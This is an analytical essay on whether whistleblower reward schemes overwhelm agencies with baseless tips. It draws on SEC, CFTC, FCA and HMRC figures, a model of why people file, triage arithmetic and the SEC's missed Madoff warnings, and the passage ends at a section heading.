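# Do whistleblower rewards flood agencies with frivolous tips? How agencies sort reports, and what an AI whistleblower scheme can learn

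## The objection, the terms and the arithmetic of sorting tips

A whistleblower reward scheme, or bounty programme, pays people whose information leads to a defined result, usually a successful enforcement action. The payment is normally a share of the money the government recovers. The United States has had such a scheme since the Civil War and now uses rewards against procurement fraud, tax evasion, securities fraud and ocean pollution. More than a dozen other countries, including Canada, Kenya and South Korea, have introduced their own schemes, according to *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021). Critics have long objected that the money attracts so many baseless reports that agencies miss the serious ones. Proposals to pay people who report wrongdoing at AI companies meet the same objection.

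The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, follows the usual American model. A tip is a report of suspected wrongdoing, whether or not the sender wants a reward. The sender can receive a reward only if the tip leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of what the authorities collect, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The agency posts a notice of each qualifying case, and the sender then has 90 days to file an award claim, which is a separate request for payment. A $20 million sanction, if collected in full, yields an award of $2 million to $6 million. At 10 percent, the smallest qualifying case yields about $100,000.

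The tax service pays 15 to 30 percent in its larger cases. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, a private person (the relator) instead files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, known as a qui tam suit, and takes a share of any money recovered. Some relators are insiders, who know of the conduct from working at or dealing with the organisation. Others are data miners, who work from public datasets and have no inside knowledge.

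### What the objection claims

Critics tend to put the objection in one sentence, but it contains at least five claims:

- Rewards raise the number of tips.
- The added tips are worse than the ones an agency would have received anyway.
- Sorting the added tips costs more than they yield.
- Serious tips get lost while staff deal with the rest.
- Innocent firms suffer, because an agency that pursues a baseless report costs them legal fees and reputation.

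Reward schemes are meant to bring in more tips, so a rise in numbers is not a defect in itself. It becomes a problem only if quality falls, and critics disagree about how that would happen. Some expect employees to invent wrongdoing for profit. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, quoted in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017), thinks outright fabrication is unlikely. She worries instead that a large bounty "could motivate individuals to view honest conduct as suspicious". Threats to punish liars will do little to deter people who sincerely mistake honest conduct for wrongdoing.

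The available cost figures are crude. Nyreröd and Spagnolo estimate that the average whistleblower claim at the SEC costs about $2,263 to process and brings in about $60,498 in sanctions. For the tax service, they put the cost at $590 and the yield at $30,664. Even if the agencies would have recovered nine-tenths of that money without whistleblowers, the remainder would cover the processing. But these are averages, and a few very large cases can keep them high even when thousands of tips are worthless. The objection is about additional tips, which might bring in nothing.

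### Frivolous, unfounded, unactionable, unused

The word "frivolous" causes much of the confusion, because people apply it to tips that fail for quite different reasons.

A frivolous tip has no factual or legal basis that the sender could reasonably believe in. For example, someone might go down a list of public companies and report each one for accounting fraud. An unfounded tip is mistaken but may be sent in good faith. A clerk might report that a company booked sales before delivery, and the contract turns out to allow it. An unactionable tip may well be true, but the agency cannot use it because it is vague, too old, too small or outside the agency's powers. A nurse might report that her hospital overbills, for instance, but give no dates, patients or amounts.

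Agencies also fail to use some sound, usable tips. Harry Markopolos sent the SEC information about Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme over nine years. At one point he showed that there were not enough options in the world for Madoff to be running the strategy he claimed. *Noise Reduction*, a 2014 article by the law professors Casey and Niblett on how to screen whistleblowers, treats the case as a failure of sorting. The SEC's present reward scheme did not exist at the time, so an agency can evidently miss a very good tip without such a scheme.

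In an order banning one person from its scheme, the SEC defines frivolous award claims, rather than frivolous tips, as those that "lack any reasonable or plausible connection" to the enforcement action. FTF News' *SEC Bars Two People from Whistleblower Program* describes one claimant who sought awards based on tips about the claimant's own mortgage foreclosure. The complaint about the foreclosure may have been sincere, but the filings were frivolous because they sought awards in unrelated cases. A count of frivolous award claims is therefore a poor guide to the number of frivolous tips.

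The share of tips that end in payment is also a poor guide to how many are useful. The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips a year and pays for very few of them, but a useful tip can go unpaid for many reasons. It may prompt an inspection of a firm, go to another regulator, or help in a case that ends below the $1 million threshold. It may repeat what the agency already knew. The sender may never ask for money; Nyreröd and Spagnolo mention a Deutsche Bank employee who turned down a large award. They also cite a press report that the SEC takes two to four years to pay, so dividing this year's awards by this year's tips compares two different sets of tips.

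An agency's capacity to bring cases also limits how many tips it can pay for. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. If an agency with that many cases received 20,000 tips and paid one person per case, it would pay for fewer than 2 tips in 100, even if every tip were true.

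Low yields also occur where informants are not paid. Casey and Niblett report that the Australian benefits agency received an average of 2,115 calls a week from unpaid informants reporting on claimants. In 2010 the calls led to reviews of more than 43,000 cases and to cuts in 7,954 payments. The cuts amount to under a fifth of the reviews and perhaps 7 in 100 of the calls.

### Why people file

The sender's choice fits in one line. A person files if

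*qR* + *m* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*s*

Here *q* is the sender's estimate of the chance of payment, *R* is the reward, and *m* stands for every other motive, from conscience to revenge. On the right, *c* is the cost of filing, including the risk to the sender's career, and *s* is the penalty for a baseless report. The penalty is multiplied by (1 − *q*) because it counts only in the cases that fail. Casey and Niblett use the same condition without *m*, and Buccirossi and colleagues use a very similar one.

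Paying only for successful tips can discourage weak ones if the reward is low enough, as an example from Casey and Niblett shows. They imagine a firm facing a $20 million sanction and employees who each lose $250,000, mostly in career prospects, by coming forward. An employee with a damning document is certain to win the reward, while one who has only heard a rumour has a 10 percent chance. If the reward is 10 percent of the sanction, the first employee expects $2 million and files, while the second expects $200,000 and stays quiet. If it is 25 percent, the second expects $500,000, so both file. The second employee starts to gain from filing once the reward exceeds 12.5 percent. A flat fee for every tip would give both employees the same incentive to file.

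For someone who knows the accusation is false, *q* is close to zero, because the agency must prove a violation and collect money before it pays. The reward then nearly drops out of the formula, however large it is, leaving the effort, the penalty and perhaps spite. The *Whistleblower Rewards FAQ* from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, answers the objection in this way, saying that a person can win a reward only by being right about the wrongdoing.

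That is a fair answer about liars, at least where investigators and courts seldom convict the innocent, but it does not deal with optimists, who believe they are right. The penalty hardly matters to them, because an honest mistake is not perjury. If filing takes twenty minutes on a web form, even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of $1 million, worth $100 on average, makes it worthwhile, and many optimists will put their chances far higher. Casey and Niblett conclude that a scheme does no meaningful screening if filing takes almost no effort or money.

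They understate the risk of reporting for insiders. An employee who reports an employer to the SEC can still lose a career over it, however easy the form is to file. The people who risk little by reporting are mostly outsiders, who tend to know less. Cutting the reward is therefore a doubtful remedy. Nyreröd and Spagnolo point out that a low reward may still attract people with poor information and little to lose, while failing to persuade those with good information and a lot to lose.

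A penalty that falls only on failed reports looks more precise. Adding a $100,000 penalty to Casey and Niblett's example does not affect the employee with the document, who cannot lose, but the employee with the rumour now needs a reward of 17 percent before filing makes sense. Real informants are rarely certain of success, though, and Casey and Niblett accept that a cautious person with strong evidence might also stay silent.

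Revenge also complicates the calculation. A dismissed worker may enjoy seeing investigators at the old firm whether or not they find anything, so this satisfaction, which is part of *m*, does not shrink when the evidence is weak. A scheme that paid no rewards would still receive such tips.

### A thousand tips

Once tips are filed, an agency decides which to close, hold, pass on or investigate, a process called triage. It can err by pursuing a baseless tip, which is a false alarm, or by closing a sound one, which is a missed report. How often each error happens depends partly on the skill of the people reading the tips and partly on the base rate, the share of incoming tips that describe serious, real violations.

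Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are serious. Its first screen passes 80 percent of the serious tips and 10 percent of the others. Even before any flood of tips, then, the screen rejects 10 serious ones. Investigators receive the other 40 along with 95 that are not serious, so about 30 percent of their 135 files are serious.

Now a reward scheme brings in 1,000 more tips, all baseless, and the screen lets through 10 percent of those as well. Investigators then have 235 files, of which still only 40 are serious. An agency with the staff to investigate all 235 still reaches every serious case, but it wastes time on 100 extra investigations. If it can manage only 135 and picks them at random, it reaches about 23 of the serious cases and misses the other 17 because of the extra tips.

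The result changes a good deal with the kind of tip that arrives:

| Tips received | Serious tips | Files that pass the screen | Serious files among them | Serious cases reached with 135 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 50 | 135 | 40 | 40 |
| Plus 1,000 baseless tips, 10 percent of which pass | 50 | 235 | 40 | about 23 |
| Plus 1,000 baseless tips, 1 percent of which pass | 50 | 145 | 40 | about 37 |
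| Plus 1,000 tips with the same mix as the original | 100 | 270 | 80 | 40 |

Plausible but wrong tips do far more harm than absurd ones, which waste little more than the time it takes to read them. If the added tips are as good on average as the old ones, the agency investigates as many serious cases as before, but it also leaves more of them uninvestigated. The assumption that the agency picks files at random is also pessimistic, since real investigators would try to take the best files first. Trying to pick the best helps less when the bad files closely resemble the good ones.

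Casey and Niblett use a similar example to work out the effect on fraud. An agency gets 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones, cannot tell them apart, and can carry out only 50 investigations, so it catches ten fraudulent firms. They calculate the expected penalty for a fraudulent firm as 20 percent of $20 million, or $4 million. It should be $2 million, because the agency catches ten of the 100 fraudulent firms, or 10 percent. Fraud earns each firm $6 million, so their conclusion that the expected penalty is too small to deter it holds with either figure.

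### Where a filter can act

An agency has more places to stop a bad tip than the single screen in the example. In the order in which a tip meets them, with the SEC's practice as illustration, they are:

1. Who may file. The SEC takes tips from anybody but refuses awards to some people, including its own staff and their close relatives. A scheme could admit only insiders. That would shut out the person with the list of companies, and also Markopolos, who did not work for Madoff.
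2. What filing requires. Anyone who wants an SEC award must sign a declaration under penalty of perjury, and an anonymous sender needs a lawyer. A qui tam suit demands much more, since the relator has to put a case before a court.
3. First reading. Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence examine every tip. Names, particular transactions and non-public documents improve its chances of going further.
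4. Routing to specialists. Promising tips go to a regional office, a specialist unit or the team already working on the matter. A reader who knows the field can reject a plausible error that a generalist would pass.
5. Investigation. This is the most reliable filter and the most expensive, and an innocent firm bears part of the expense.
6. Payment. The agency checks whether the tip really contributed to the result. By this stage the check protects the reward money, and it spares investigators work only if would-be senders expect it and hold back.
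7. Sanctions for abuse. The SEC can permanently bar someone who knowingly makes materially false statements, or who files three or more frivolous award claims. The wording of the regulation, the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, matters here. The three strikes are award applications, and the SEC imposes the bar while it considers one. A person who sends hundreds of baseless tips and never asks for money stays out of its reach.

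## Britain's refusal to pay whistleblowers in 2014 and its later change of course

In 2013, after a run of banking scandals, a British parliamentary commission asked the country's financial regulators to study how whistleblower rewards were working in the United States. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, carried out the study. In July 2014 they told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they did not intend to pay whistleblowers. In November 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began offering informants up to 30 percent of the tax it collects with their help.

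### What the regulators knew

The FCA and PRA made their case in a seven-page note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014). Their staff had visited the United States together in autumn 2013 and met the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, and the Justice Department, as well as a whistleblower support group and lawyers for both whistleblowers and accused firms. The FCA also sent an employee to work at the SEC and study its scheme. The two regulators concluded that none of the US agencies had seen a significant rise in the number or quality of reports.

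That was a fair description of the SEC's numbers in 2013. The agency received 3,001 tips in fiscal 2012, the scheme's first full year, and 3,238 the year after, according to the annual figures collected in Lockhart's *The Inside Track* (2024). By then it had paid five people. But the visitors came too early to judge the quality of the tips. Nyreröd's doctoral thesis, *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, puts the typical time from tip to award at around four years, so most of the tips that would eventually earn money were still queued or under investigation.

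The regulators allowed for this in one place, writing that there was "as yet" no empirical evidence that rewards improved reporting. But in their conclusions they predicted that rewards "will not encourage whistleblowing". They were also worried about abuse before the visit. They had already raised those worries with the parliamentary commission, which published its report that June, before the visit took place.

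### The reasons and the replies

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo was "furious" about the note, Nyreröd recalls, and asked Nyreröd, then an employee, to gather the evidence against it. *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021), the review that eventually resulted, compares what officials and others had claimed about rewards with independent research. Lockhart, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, used the note's arguments as a checklist. She read the literature, interviewed 39 people in Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States, and then tried out the findings on British officials, campaigners and whistleblowers. She chose interviewees for their experience of rewards, and the six North American officials among them were judging schemes they ran or had run.

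The regulators' prediction about the number of reports now looks wrong. Tips to the SEC reached 18,354 in fiscal 2023, about six times the 2012 figure. The 2023 count includes bulk filings by two people, which Lockhart does not exclude, but tips had already quadrupled by 2022. It is harder to say how much of the growth came from rewards, because the FCA paid nothing and its whistleblowing cases still rose by 55 percent between 2011 and 2012 and by another 42 percent the year after.

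The evidence on quality is weaker. Lockhart infers that quality rose from the sums that whistleblower cases have brought in, including more than $6.3 billion in sanctions at the SEC. These totals show that some tips are very valuable, but they don't measure the quality of the average tip. One of the six officials she interviewed described informants who supplied "an insider's manual" to schemes that investigators would otherwise have missed, but all six accepted that rewards inevitably bring in information of varying quality. Her better evidence is Dey and colleagues' statistical study of False Claims Act suits, in which larger rewards led to more suits and a higher chance of settlement.

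The regulators also warned of "malicious reporting", though the people they described were "opportunists and uninformed parties passing on speculative rumours or public information". Most of these people would be mistaken or hopeful rather than malicious. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that rewards would not raise the number of reports, since both can be true only if rewards led to fewer good reports as well as more bad ones.

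Nyreröd accepts that every scheme attracts hopeless claims and asks whether the workload is unusual. The SEC and the US tax service each received about 15,000 whistleblower claims a year when he wrote. FinCEN, the American anti-money-laundering agency, had around 300 employees and received more than 1.5 million reports of suspicious activity a year from banks and other deposit-takers alone. But an agency can receive reports on that scale without acting on them, and Nyreröd also notes the accusation that FinCEN stood by while banks laundered money.

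South Korea's anti-corruption commission received so many frivolous claims, and wasted so much effort on them, that the country restricted rewards to internal whistleblowers. This example, from one of Nyreröd's footnotes, supports the British regulators' case better than anything in their own note. Nyreröd treats the restriction as a remedy for extreme cases. Milder remedies include a higher threshold, a filing fee, fines for fraudulent reports and a ban on repeat offenders.

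Kohn, Revuelta and Schweller (2024), who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, offer a different reply in *Revisiting Old Arguments Against Whistleblower Awards as UK Reconsiders Their Implementation*. They point out that the SEC has disqualified people for abusing its process in only five documented instances. That figure is little guide to the number of baseless tips, because the rule disqualifying people for frivolous filing covers only award claims.

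The regulators also feared entrapment, in which a trader would lure colleagues into an insider-dealing plot in order to report them and collect a reward. Lockhart found no sign of this in practice and cites a National Whistleblower Center review of more than 10,000 cases that found no example. The Center campaigns for rewards, and a successful trap might never come to light, but the lack of a single known case over so many years is some evidence that entrapment is rare.

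The regulators called the American arrangements "complex, and therefore costly" but gave no figure. Nyreröd responds that the SEC's whistleblower office had about 30 employees in 2017, under 1 percent of the agency's staff, and the tax service's had 47 in 2022, or 0.06 percent. Those numbers leave out the investigators elsewhere in each agency who do much of the work. Lockhart cites a calculation that administering the CFTC's program for ten years cost almost $21 million, while whistleblower cases brought in more than $2.6 billion after the agency paid those costs and the awards. As with the estimates for the SEC and the tax service, some of that money might have come in anyway.

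The North American officials told Lockhart that they rely on private lawyers to screen tips, and those still in their jobs give priority to tips from lawyers they trust. The lawyers have a reason to screen well because they typically take 33 to 40 percent of an award and get nothing if the tip fails. Agencies in a country without such lawyers would have to do more of the sorting themselves. The British regulators had seen these legal fees as a drawback of rewards.

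The regulators also feared that a paid witness would look unreliable in court, but American lawyers told Lockhart that whistleblowers seldom testify, because their information leads investigators to other evidence. They expected rewards to draw employees away from reporting inside their firms. In Ontario, whose securities regulator pays rewards, 63 percent of whistleblowers had reported internally first, and most of those went outside because they believed the firm had done nothing. Finally, the regulators objected that rewards do nothing for most whistleblowers. Lockhart agrees, and by her count about 0.5 percent of SEC tips have ended in a payment. She wants rewards to be combined with protection and compensation for everyone else.

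The regulators' remaining objection concerned public perception. They thought giving millions to well-paid bankers for doing a public duty would be a "substantial shift in UK policy norms". Nyreröd replies that Britain paid informers from the eighth century until 1951. The regulators acknowledged that HMRC, the competition authority and the police still did so, but they distinguished covert informants from whistleblowers. One law enforcement officer conceded to Lockhart that this might look hypocritical. The officer's agency regularly pays sources who took part in the crime, yet people expect anyone called a whistleblower to be "squeaky clean".

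By 2018 the public defence of the policy rested largely on local norms. After the National Whistleblower Center sent the Bank of England a rebuttal, Woods (2018), the head of the PRA, did not contest its American evidence. He wrote that the size of fines was the wrong measure of the PRA's whistleblowing rules. He also wrote that views on rewards reflect "local legal, political and social norms", a disagreement that SEC data could not settle.

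### The tax authority starts to pay

The shift came from bodies that prosecute crime or collect money. The competition authority, which already paid for tips about cartels, raised its maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In February 2024 Nick Ephgrave, the new director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, said at RUSI, "I think we should pay whistleblowers." That May the Labour politician David Lammy promised a reward scheme if his party won power. But whistleblowing reform appeared in neither Labour's manifesto nor the new government's first legislative programme, according to Mondaq's *Rewarding whistleblowers will only be effective as part of a wider package*.

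HMRC already paid informants at its discretion, with no set formula, and the awards were typically small. It paid about £1 million in total in 2023/24, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025), and £852,438 the year after, according to GB News' *Households could get thousands by snitching on neighbours in HMRC tax crackdown*.

HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion* sets out the new rules. An informant can receive 15 to 30 percent of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if the information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million. The award in the smallest qualifying case would therefore be between £225,000 and £450,000. A single award at the lowest rate on £5.7 million of tax would exceed the total HMRC paid informants in 2024/25.

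HMRC took its reward percentages from the American tax service, but payment remains at HMRC's discretion. Nyreröd and Spagnolo warn that a scheme can lose much of its effect if insiders cannot count on being paid.

The exclusions cover most of the hazards in the 2014 note. HMRC will not pay the taxpayer involved, or anyone who planned and started the evasion. It will not pay civil servants for what they learned at work, people legally required to disclose the information or keep it secret, or people acting for somebody else. Informants can report anonymously, but they will not be paid if they do. HMRC also will not pay for information that it may already have or could have found through routine checks, which should discourage people who only search public records. It tells informants not to investigate further or encourage anyone to commit a crime.

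Informants fill in a web form, with up to 1,200 characters on the activity and 500 on the supporting evidence, and estimate the sum involved. This is easy, so it will deter few people with weak tips. The £1.5 million threshold may deter some, but an outsider can rarely know how much tax a company owes, and someone convinced that a neighbour is cheating may guess a sum above it. The form takes no attachments, which keeps reports short, but the first reader sees only a description of the evidence and must ask for the documents needed to tell a strong report from a plausible one.

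Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* lists a rise in vexatious reports and a strain on HMRC's capacity among the scheme's risks. HMRC's *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants* include a video aimed at the relatives, friends and acquaintances of rich people as well as at employees. Some of these potential informants will know a great deal, and some will have personal motives for reporting, such as a divorce. HMRC warns that years may pass between a report and a payment, so any flood would show up in the number of reports long before anyone could use the awards to judge the quality of those reports.

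### Reports to a regulator that does not pay

The FCA still relies on unpaid reports, and it publishes what becomes of them. It received 1,375 in the year to March 2026, according to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), and closed 1,252, some of them from earlier years:

| What the FCA did | Reports closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took significant action, such as enforcement or restricting a firm's permissions | 59 | 5% |
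| Took other action to reduce harm, such as a visit or a request for information | 464 | 37% |
| Took no direct action, but used the report to inform its work | 662 | 53% |
| Kept the report for reference only, because it indicated no harm | 43 | 3% |
| Closed it as a duplicate, very thin or outside the FCA's remit | 24 | 2% |

About 5 percent of the reports, those in the last two rows, look worthless, but the share of noise could be much higher. The FCA counts a report as informing its work even when it contains too little information to act on or raises no regulatory issue, so the 662 reports in the middle row could include many that another agency would call unactionable. If all of them were, 58 percent of the reports would be noise. Some of the 464 above them may also be false alarms, because a visit or a request for information can find nothing wrong.

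The share of reports leading to significant action also varies from quarter to quarter. It was 3 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to FX News Group's *FCA receives 281 new whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025*, and 9 percent in the next, according to FIN.'s *FCA publishes latest whistleblowing data*. With fewer than 300 closures a quarter, a handful of cases can shift the share that much.

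The FCA's predecessor received 138 whistleblower reports in 2007/08, and the FCA received 1,340 in 2014/15, according to Professional Security's *Whistle blower rules*. Reports rose almost tenfold in those seven years without any reward. The latest annual total, eleven years later, is barely higher than the 2014/15 total.

The FCA reports that 42 percent of the reports it receives lead to action, while only a tiny share of SEC tips end in an award. This gap doesn't show that rewards lower the quality of tips, because the two figures measure different outcomes. The FCA supervises the firms it hears about, so it can respond with a visit and count that as action, whereas many useful SEC tips never qualify for an award. In 2014 the British regulators reported that less than 1 percent of their whistleblowing cases led to fines, which is much closer to the American figure. The agencies also hear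 from different people, since Britain's whistleblowing law protects workers and the FCA's channel caters mainly to them, while the SEC invites tips from anybody. Comparing reports to a single agency before and after it begins to pay would avoid most of these problems, and this could be done with HMRC's reports from before and after November 2025.

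## The US Securities and Exchange Commission: 27,000 tips, 12,000 of them from two people

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025, nine times as many as in the first full year of its reward scheme. But two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

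| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else | People given awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,000 | 68 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 | 47 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | 48 |

According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, excluding those from the two people. The pair therefore account for the entire 36 percent rise in the total between those years. In 2025 they sent fewer tips while everyone else sent about a third more, and the total rose by only 8 percent. Tips from everyone else therefore grew in 2025, even though the total rose much faster in 2024.

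Rewards probably don't explain the jump in 2025. The SEC also takes referrals from other bodies and reports from people who don't ask to join the reward scheme. In total, it received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year, nearly 19 percent more than the year before, according to JD Supra's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities*. Subtracting the whistleblower tips shows that reports from outside the scheme also grew by about a third, from roughly 20,000 in 2024 to 27,000 in 2025.

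The SEC does not publish what the two people wrote, but their tips must have fallen into more than one subject category, because they sent about 44 percent of all tips and the largest category, market manipulation, makes up only 28 percent. Their large share also makes the SEC's breakdown by subject a poor guide to what the other senders reported.

The time these tips take depends on how quickly staff can review each one. At ten minutes each, 12,000 tips take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one employee's working year. At an hour each, they would occupy six or seven employees for a year. At Nyreröd and Spagnolo's average of $2,263 per claim, they would cost $27 million, which is surely far too high for tips from two people the staff already know. But if staff learn to skip anything from a familiar name, they could miss a tip that is true.

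### Years between a tip and an award

In 2025, 48 people received awards, or fewer than 2 for every 1,000 tips that arrived that year (about 3 if the pair's tips are left out). But few, if any, of them could have sent their tips in 2025, because the SEC first has to win or settle a case and wait for award claims. Staff then issue a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest, before the Commission makes a final order. If the process takes about four years, which Nyreröd gives as typical, most of the 48 sent their tips around 2021. The agency received about 12,200 tips that year, so the rate would be about 4 recipients per 1,000 tips.

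The two people sent about half of the 52,000 tips that arrived in 2024 and 2025. Unless many of their tips succeed, awards in 2028 and 2029 will look few compared with that total, however good the other 26,000 tips were.

Award figures vary widely for reasons unrelated to the tips now arriving. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It still ended that year with 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 worth about $60 million. Smoak (2026) reports these figures in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, but still sees the agency growing stingier with its awards. In 2024 the total was $255 million, but Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that two people shared about $98 million of it.

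The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, received about 1,700 tips in fiscal 2024, roughly a fourteenth of the SEC's total. Yet it too has paid out more than $158 million, in just 15 awards, according to a September report (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). A few big cases largely determine these sums, and an agency can find them without tens of thousands of tips.

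### From the web form to an investigator

A sender fills in the SEC's online form or its paper equivalent, which asks what happened and when, who was involved, how the sender learned of it and what evidence exists. The sender can attach documents, which HMRC's form does not allow. To be considered for an award, the sender must also answer "yes" to questions about joining the whistleblower scheme, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. People who would have reported anyway can therefore enter the scheme with little extra effort beyond making a declaration under penalty of perjury.

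The tip then goes into a central database, the Tips, Complaints and Referrals system. Staff must also enter tips they receive by letter or telephone. The Office of Market Intelligence, part of the enforcement division, evaluates the tips and can search for earlier reports about the same firm or person. This makes weak tips more useful, because one vague complaint about a broker may not be enough to act on, but ten from different customers may justify an investigation. With bulk filing, however, ten complaints from one person may look like a pattern unless staff count senders instead of tips.

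Staff in the office send promising tips on to investigators, pass some to the SEC's examiners or another regulator, and close the rest. In practice, closing a tip is not very different from holding it, because it stays in the database and staff can go back to it if a second report arrives two years later.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and pays no rewards, relies much more heavily on pooling reports. In 2024, its Sentinel database received nearly two million reports in the ten largest fraud categories alone, according to GAO. The FTC and other law enforcement agencies search the database for patterns and possible targets, but the FTC does not resolve individual reports. This works for scams with thousands of victims who can each describe the same trick. It would work badly for accounting fraud known to three people in a finance department, because the agency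 might receive only one report.

The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence still evaluates tips, according to GAO's March 2026 account, but much around that process has changed since 2025. In April 2025 the SEC put its regional enforcement staff under deputy directors for the West, Northeast and Southeast, and its specialist units under another, according to Troutman (2025). It has lost hundreds of enforcement employees over two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. It has also set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI), which WilmerHale expects to spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review.

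Enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026. The agency's leaders say they don't measure success by case counts, and fewer cases overall could still include more of the serious ones. But if the agency has less capacity to investigate, more sound tips will go unused even if the number of bad tips doesn't rise. In the example of the thousand tips, cutting investigations does the same damage as adding plausible but baseless tips.

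### Nine years of warnings about Madoff

The SEC built its central database after it missed Harry Markopolos's warning about Bernard Madoff, the best-documented missed report in its history. Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to copy Madoff's strategy, and he concluded that nobody could earn such steady returns in the way Madoff described. He took his doubts to the SEC's Boston office in 2000. The agency's inspector general, who investigates the SEC itself, described what happened next in a 2009 report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*.

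The Boston office seems never to have forwarded the first complaint. Markopolos sent a fuller one in 2001, and Boston forwarded it to New York, where staff decided against an inquiry a day after receiving it. In 2005 he sent a long document listing about thirty warning signs. Boston staff urged their New York colleagues to take it seriously, and New York opened an investigation.

The investigators knew little about Ponzi schemes. They were wary of Markopolos partly because he was neither Madoff's employee nor an investor, and they spent much of their effort on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser. When they questioned Madoff in 2006, he gave them his account number at the clearing house that holds American shares. Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected this to expose him, since a check would have shown that the shares he claimed to hold did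 not exist. The staff never checked the account. Madoff registered, the staff closed the case, and the fraud went on until he confessed in December 2008.

Other parts of the agency had also looked into Madoff. In 2004 and 2005, examiners in Washington and New York were investigating his firm at the same time and didn't know about each other until he told them. The inspector general counted six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008, along with three examinations and two investigations.

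Mary Schapiro, who became head of the SEC in January 2009, brought in the MITRE Corporation to review how the agency handled tips, which were scattered among its offices. The SEC set up the Office of Market Intelligence in 2010 and switched on the central database in March 2011.

A database can keep a complaint from getting lost in Boston and show two teams that they are looking at the same firm. It would have helped much less with Markopolos's 2005 complaint, which reached investigators who then failed to test its central claim. A flood of reward-seekers can't explain that failure either, because the SEC then paid only for tips about insider trading and had given five people a total of $159,537 in about twenty years. Markopolos noted in the complaint that he could expect no reward if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which he thought was by far the more likely explanation.

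The investigators' doubts about an outsider are also a warning for anyone designing a filter. It makes sense to read insiders' tips first because insiders usually know more, but an outsider's calculation shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, particularly when a phone call can check it.

### Award claims and the three-strikes bar

Far fewer people file award claims than tips. In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 individuals and refused 275, a success rate of about 15 percent. It also issued 198 preliminary summary dispositions under a shortened procedure that staff can use for claims that are easy to reject, such as those filed too late or those from people whose information never reached the investigators. These claimants have 30 days to object instead of the usual 60.

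Most of the grounds for refusing a claim have little to do with whether the tip was true. The SEC may have asked for the information before the person offered it, the information may not have been original, or the investigators may not have used it. This last ground could cover a sound tip that a first reader wrongly closed. If the SEC later brings the same case with someone else's help, the first sender has no right to an award. An agency that misses good tips will therefore refuse some deserving people, and a count of refusals will not distinguish them from people whose claims had no merit.

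Some award claims are plainly hopeless. Anyone who has sent the SEC a tip can watch its notices of qualifying cases and apply for an award in each. Since 2020 the agency has been able to ban people permanently after three frivolous claims, though it gives them a chance to withdraw a claim before counting it toward the three. It banned five people in fiscal 2025. One claimant barred in an earlier year had filed more than 1,600 claims.

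These claims can hurt people with sound ones. SEC officials told GAO that many applicants may pursue the same case with no clear connection between their tips and its outcome, and that dealing with them delays payment to those who deserve it. The officials worry that slow payment weakens the incentive to come forward. For someone who discounts future money at 10 percent a year, $1 million four years from now is worth about $680,000 today, and two more years of waiting reduce that to about $560,000. An insider with a career to lose might decide that this is no longer enough. The agency would then lose a good tip because of frivolous claims, and the loss would not show up in any statistics.

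Only award claims count as strikes, so the bar does not by itself stop mass tipping. A barred person can no longer win a reward but can still send tips, and the reward may never have mattered much to someone who writes out of anger or conviction. The pair sent thousands of tips in each of three years, all after the rule took effect.

The SEC also uses tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, to block automated submissions. But 14,000 tips a year from two people is about 19 each per day, which someone with enough free time could submit by hand by pasting from a document.

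### Why counting bars understates false reports

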